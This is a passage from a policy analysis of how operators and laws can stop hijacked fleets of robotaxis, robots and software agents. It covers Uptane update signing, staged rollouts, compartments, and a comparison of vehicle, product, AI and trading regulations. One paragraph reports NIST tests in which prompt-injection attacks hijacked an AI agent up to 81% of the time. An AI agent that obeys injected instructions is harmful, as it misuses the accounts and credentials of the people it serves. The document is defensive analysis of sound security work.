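Uptane, an open standard for updating vehicle software, divides control of updates between two services. One stores the approved software, along with a description of it that the company signs using keys kept offline. The other selects the version each car should install and signs those instructions with an online key, because they change constantly. The car's main computer installs an update only if the signed information from both services matches. An intruder who takes over the online service can withhold updates or send approved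 ones to the wrong cars, but can't make the main computer accept the intruder's own software. Smaller computers in the car may check only the online service's signature, so they are less protected.

Uptane's signed instructions also have expiry dates, so a car can detect an attacker who keeps sending it an old set. Signing does not protect against malicious code added before the company signs the software. The operator can reduce this risk by distributing the offline keys among several people and applying a k-of-n rule to each release.

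Staging limits the damage if a bad update gets through anyway. The operator sends each release to perhaps 1% of the fleet, watches those machines, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. This would have caught the faulty CrowdStrike file, but malicious code could behave normally until the whole fleet had installed it. Staging also delays urgent repairs. If the operator creates a faster route for emergencies, it has to be protected at least as well as the normal one, since an attacker would prefer the faster route too.

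Researchers have analysed Uptane's design in detail, but there appears to be no public trial from 2025 or 2026 in which a team took over a working robotaxi company's update server and tried to get past these checks.

### Building compartments

An operator can divide a fleet into compartments by giving each group of machines its own server, update schedule, and credentials for machines and staff. Each server should reject credentials from other groups, even valid ones. No single administrator account should have access to every group, and each group's backups should be kept separate, or an intruder could destroy them all together.

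In line with Vivek and colleagues' traffic model, the operator should mix the groups across the city, though this complicates dispatch. The nearest free car may belong to another group, so the servers need a link to pass customers' requests between them. That link should carry only trip requests, since an intruder could otherwise use it to move from one group to the next.

Compartments also make total failure of the kill switch less likely, though partial failure becomes more likely. If 20 equal groups each had a separate switch with its own five key holders, and each switch failed 0.86% of the time, there would be about a 16% chance that at least one group kept running when the operator tried to stop them all. But each group is only 5% of the fleet, and the chance that every group kept running would be negligible. A thief who obtained one group's stop keys could stop only that 5% of the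 cars.

That arrangement needs 100 key holders. Few companies have that many people they would trust with the job, so most would give the same five people keys to every group. A thief who stole three people's keys could then stop the whole fleet. A more realistic plan might use four or five groups whose key holders only partly overlap.

Separate servers and keys also don't help if an attacker can exploit the same software flaw in every car. Staggering updates across the groups gives some protection against new flaws, but not against an old one that every version contains. Running different driving software in each group would help more, though it would multiply the cost of development and testing. No fleet operator has published a test of its compartments, so outsiders can't tell how many machines an attacker could reach with one stolen credential.

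## What the law requires of fleet operators

Operators could build most of these stop designs now, but few laws require them to. To protect against a hijack, a law would need to require that an operator can stop its whole fleet, that someone tests this ability, and that it still works when an attacker tries to misuse or block it. Vehicle rules mostly deal with one car in trouble, and cybersecurity rules mostly deal with how a company manages risk. Each only partly covers stopping a whole fleet during an attack.

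### International vehicle rules

UN Regulation 155 sets cybersecurity requirements for cars, buses, trucks and other road vehicles. It applies in the European Union, Japan and many other countries, but not in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) requires a manufacturer to have a system for finding risks, testing defences and responding to attacks. The system has to cover each type of vehicle until the last one is off the road. An approval authority certifies the system for up to three years. The authority also tests a vehicle of each type, concentrating on the risks rated as high.

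An annex to the regulation lists threats that manufacturers must consider, including attacks through the servers that communicate with their vehicles, so the regulation covers hijacks through a fleet server. But it doesn't require a way to stop the fleet, and testing one vehicle can't show whether a company could regain control of thousands. Manufacturers must deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe", which could mean hours or months.

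Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority. A taxi company that buys approved cars and runs them from its own server may have no duties under the regulation.

UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect software updates against tampering. If an update fails, the car must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state. That fallback would help with an update that visibly breaks the car, but not with malicious software that installs correctly. The regulation also doesn't require manufacturers to release updates in stages.

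In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must have audited safety management, monitor their vehicles on the road, and show that the software drives at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, show that the drafts relied more on safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. That makes sense for driving, because no single test can cover it. A fleet stop is much easier to test, since an inspector could order 50 cars to park and time how long they take.

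### California

California comes closest to requiring a fleet stop. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules in April 2026 that let local emergency officials declare an area off limits to driverless cars. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* gives a company two minutes after receiving the official's electronic message to order its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

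The deadline applies to the order, not to the cars' departure. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the agency changed its draft to say this after commenters objected that the original wording went beyond state law. The DMV's public announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), is firmer, stating that any car already inside must leave and that companies could lose their permits if cars break the restriction. The difference matters because cars can take a long time to obey, as the San Francisco blackout suggests.

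Since 1 July 2026, companies running light driverless vehicles have also had to certify that they answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. Waymo sometimes took far longer during the blackout. The staff who answer must know the car's situation, and the company must have remote staff who can immobilise the car or move it as an emergency official directs.

These powers create new ways to give a fleet false orders. An attacker could clear a district of robotaxis by forging an official's message, or might get a car moved by impersonating a firefighter on the phone. A company that obeys within two minutes has little time to check who is asking, so it needs to arrange secure credentials with officials in advance.

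The rules also require companies to certify that their vehicles meet current industry standards for defending against cyber-attacks and "false vehicle control commands". Companies must monitor each driverless car over a redundant communications network and describe what the car will do if the link fails. They must also explain how a car can come to a controlled stop after a failure, away from traffic where practicable. Such a plan might have prevented much of the trouble in Wuhan.

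However, the DMV relies mainly on the company's own certifications and descriptions. It can ask outside experts to review the company's safety case, which is the structured argument that its cars are safe enough. But the application doesn't require the company to run a drill in which it stops its fleet while a simulated intruder controls the server.

The DMV can also restrict a fleet's size, area, hours or types of road, and can do so immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". It used this power on 11 November 2026 to ban Waymo's cars from California's freeways. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

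The ban worked because Waymo controlled its cars and complied. If an intruder had controlled them, changing Waymo's permit would not have affected where they drove.

### China's pause on permits

On 29 April 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles after the Wuhan outage. The Star carried the report as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. The pause kept companies from adding robotaxis, starting test projects or expanding to new cities. Three national agencies also told local governments to review their own safety and improve monitoring.

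The pause has since ended, at least in some cities. Bloomberg reported in July that China was gradually issuing permits again after an industry-wide review finished in late June, and that Momenta received one of the first, for trials in Shenzhen (carried by The Star as *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, 2026). In October, Xpeng announced a permit to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

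A permit freeze limits how many cars the next failure can affect, but it doesn't stop those already on the road. Pony AI and WeRide kept operating throughout. Regulators have not published what the review required, so it is unclear whether any company had to demonstrate a safe mass stop. The cause of the Wuhan outage is also still secret, so other operators can't check their own fleets for the same fault.

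China's mandatory national standards for vehicle cybersecurity and software updates began applying to new vehicle types in January 2026 and broadly resemble the UN regulations. The government is drafting further rules for highly automated cars.

### Restrictions on foreign-made fleets

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars. It covers the hardware and software that connect a car to outside networks, as well as the software that drives it. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control can't sell such cars in the United States even if they build them there. The rule leaves out vehicles over 10,000 pounds, including full-size buses like the Yutong model tested in Norway.

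In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment, added drones and critical drone components made in any foreign country to its list of equipment that poses a national security risk. New models on the list can't get the approval they need for sale, though the commission soon exempted some. Owners can keep flying models the commission had already approved. Neither the car rule nor the drone listing covers household robots or humanoids.

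The security argument for these restrictions is that a manufacturer with an update channel can change every machine it has sold, and its government could force it to. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Inspecting the machines doesn't remove this risk, because the manufacturer could send harmful software afterwards.

Critics can reply that domestic fleets have the same weaknesses. An outsider gained command of Tesla's cars through an American server, and attackers disabled modems of Viasat, an American company.

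The critics are right about outside intruders, but they don't answer the argument about the manufacturer itself. Excluding a supplier is reasonable if the main threat is the supplier's own government. It does little against other attackers, and could make common-mode failures worse if buyers all switch to the same few approved suppliers. Requiring an independent local company to approve every update would protect against both a manufacturer under pressure and an intruder in the manufacturer's server, provided the local company actually examined the software.

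### Connected products and AI agents

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected products, including robot vacuums and talking toys, but not cars approved under the EU's vehicle rules. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers who learn that an attacker is exploiting a flaw, or that a severe security incident has occurred, have had to report it within 24 hours. A fuller report is due within 72 hours, and a final report later. From 11 December 2027, when the Act's main requirements apply, manufacturers will have to design products securely, fix flaws without delay and normally provide security updates for at least five years.

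Most of the robot flaws described earlier would probably not have triggered the 24-hour duty, because researchers found them and there was no clear evidence of malicious use. The main requirements should address delays like SharkNinja's four-month one, but they don't require a manufacturer to be able to stop all its products at once.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, is more relevant to robots that move on their own. A human supervisor must, where relevant, be able to stop such a machine remotely or send it to a safe position. Its control system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. These requirements could cover a robot like Yarbo's mower, but they apply to the design of each machine and do not cover stopping a whole fleet at once.

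The EU's AI Act has similar requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. People overseeing such a system must be able to halt it in a safe state, and the system must resist outsiders who try to change how it behaves. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties will apply to few of the fleets discussed here, because the Act leaves road vehicles mostly to vehicle law and an ordinary robot vacuum is unlikely to count as high-risk.

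Governments have mostly offered voluntary guidance on hijacked software agents. In January 2025 the AI safety institute at NIST, the American standards agency, published tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, but new attacks designed for that agent succeeded 81% of the time. The model is long out of date, but the result still shows that an agent that passes a test made of known attacks may be vulnerable to new ones. In January 2026 NIST asked the public for advice on securing agents.

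In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. It advised them to limit the damage a successful injection can do. For an agent with accounts, that mostly means limiting its credentials.

### Kill switches in financial markets

Financial regulators have the most developed legal kill switches, partly because trading programs were causing expensive accidents long before robotaxis carried passengers.

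The SEC's market access rule, 15c3-5, applies to brokers that connect themselves or their customers to American exchanges. A broker must have controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to have the wrong price or size. The broker must generally have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards, so an intruder who captures a customer's trading agent can't simply switch them off. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's software ran out of control, so it doesn't guarantee that brokers will prevent such failures.

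The EU is more explicit. Rules that supplement its main law on financial markets require investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders on every trading venue. The firm must know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, so it can cancel one program's orders without stopping everything. Trading venues must also have a kill function, which gives the firm a second way to cancel orders if it loses control of its own systems.

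These firms must also test their shutdown arrangements and simulate cyber-attacks every year. This is the only regime discussed here that clearly requires a kill switch, tests of the shutdown and tests against an attacker. But a firm could satisfy it by running the two tests separately. It doesn't have to show that it can cancel its orders while an intruder is trying to prevent that.

Cancelling orders leaves existing positions open and doesn't revoke stolen tokens. The European rules apply to investment firms, so they don't cover a private owner's bot trading cryptocurrency through Telegram.

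### The regimes compared

| Regime | Must the operator be able to stop the fleet? | Must someone test the stop? | Must the stop withstand an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | No | No | Only general vehicle security |
| California's driverless car rules | Partly: immobilise a car, or order a fleet out of an area | No required drill | Only general defences, which the company certifies |
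| China's 2026 permit review | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| US limits on foreign cars and drones | No | No | No, though they exclude some suppliers |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No | No | Only general product security, from December 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | For some machines individually, from January 2027 | As part of checking the design | Yes, for foreseeable attacks on the controls |
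| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | For each system, from December 2027 or August 2028 | General testing of the system | Only general resistance to attack |
| NIST and British agent guidance | No binding duty | No binding duty | No binding duty |
| SEC market access rule | Brokers must block orders over set limits | Annual review | Partly: the broker must keep control |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Yes, for unfilled orders | Yes, annually | Annual attack tests, but not necessarily of the stop |

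Pavement delivery robots have the largest gap in legal coverage of any physical machines. They share space with pedestrians but don't belong to any of the vehicle categories in Regulation 155. Many American states have laws for them, typically covering weight, speed, brakes and insurance. Pennsylvania allows robots weighing up to 550 pounds without cargo to travel at 12 miles per hour in pedestrian areas, where a hijacked robot of that size could seriously injure someone.

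The EU will have reasonable security requirements for household robots from December 2027, but American owners depend much more on the manufacturer's choices. A rule about stopping movement would do little to make a companion robot like Eiliko safer, because it can do harm through what it says.

Software agents that hold accounts are also poorly covered unless they trade for a regulated firm. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products, including installed software, but generally not to services that run entirely online. An agent like Drift could therefore hold tokens for hundreds of companies without any of these laws requiring its operator to show how quickly it could revoke them all.
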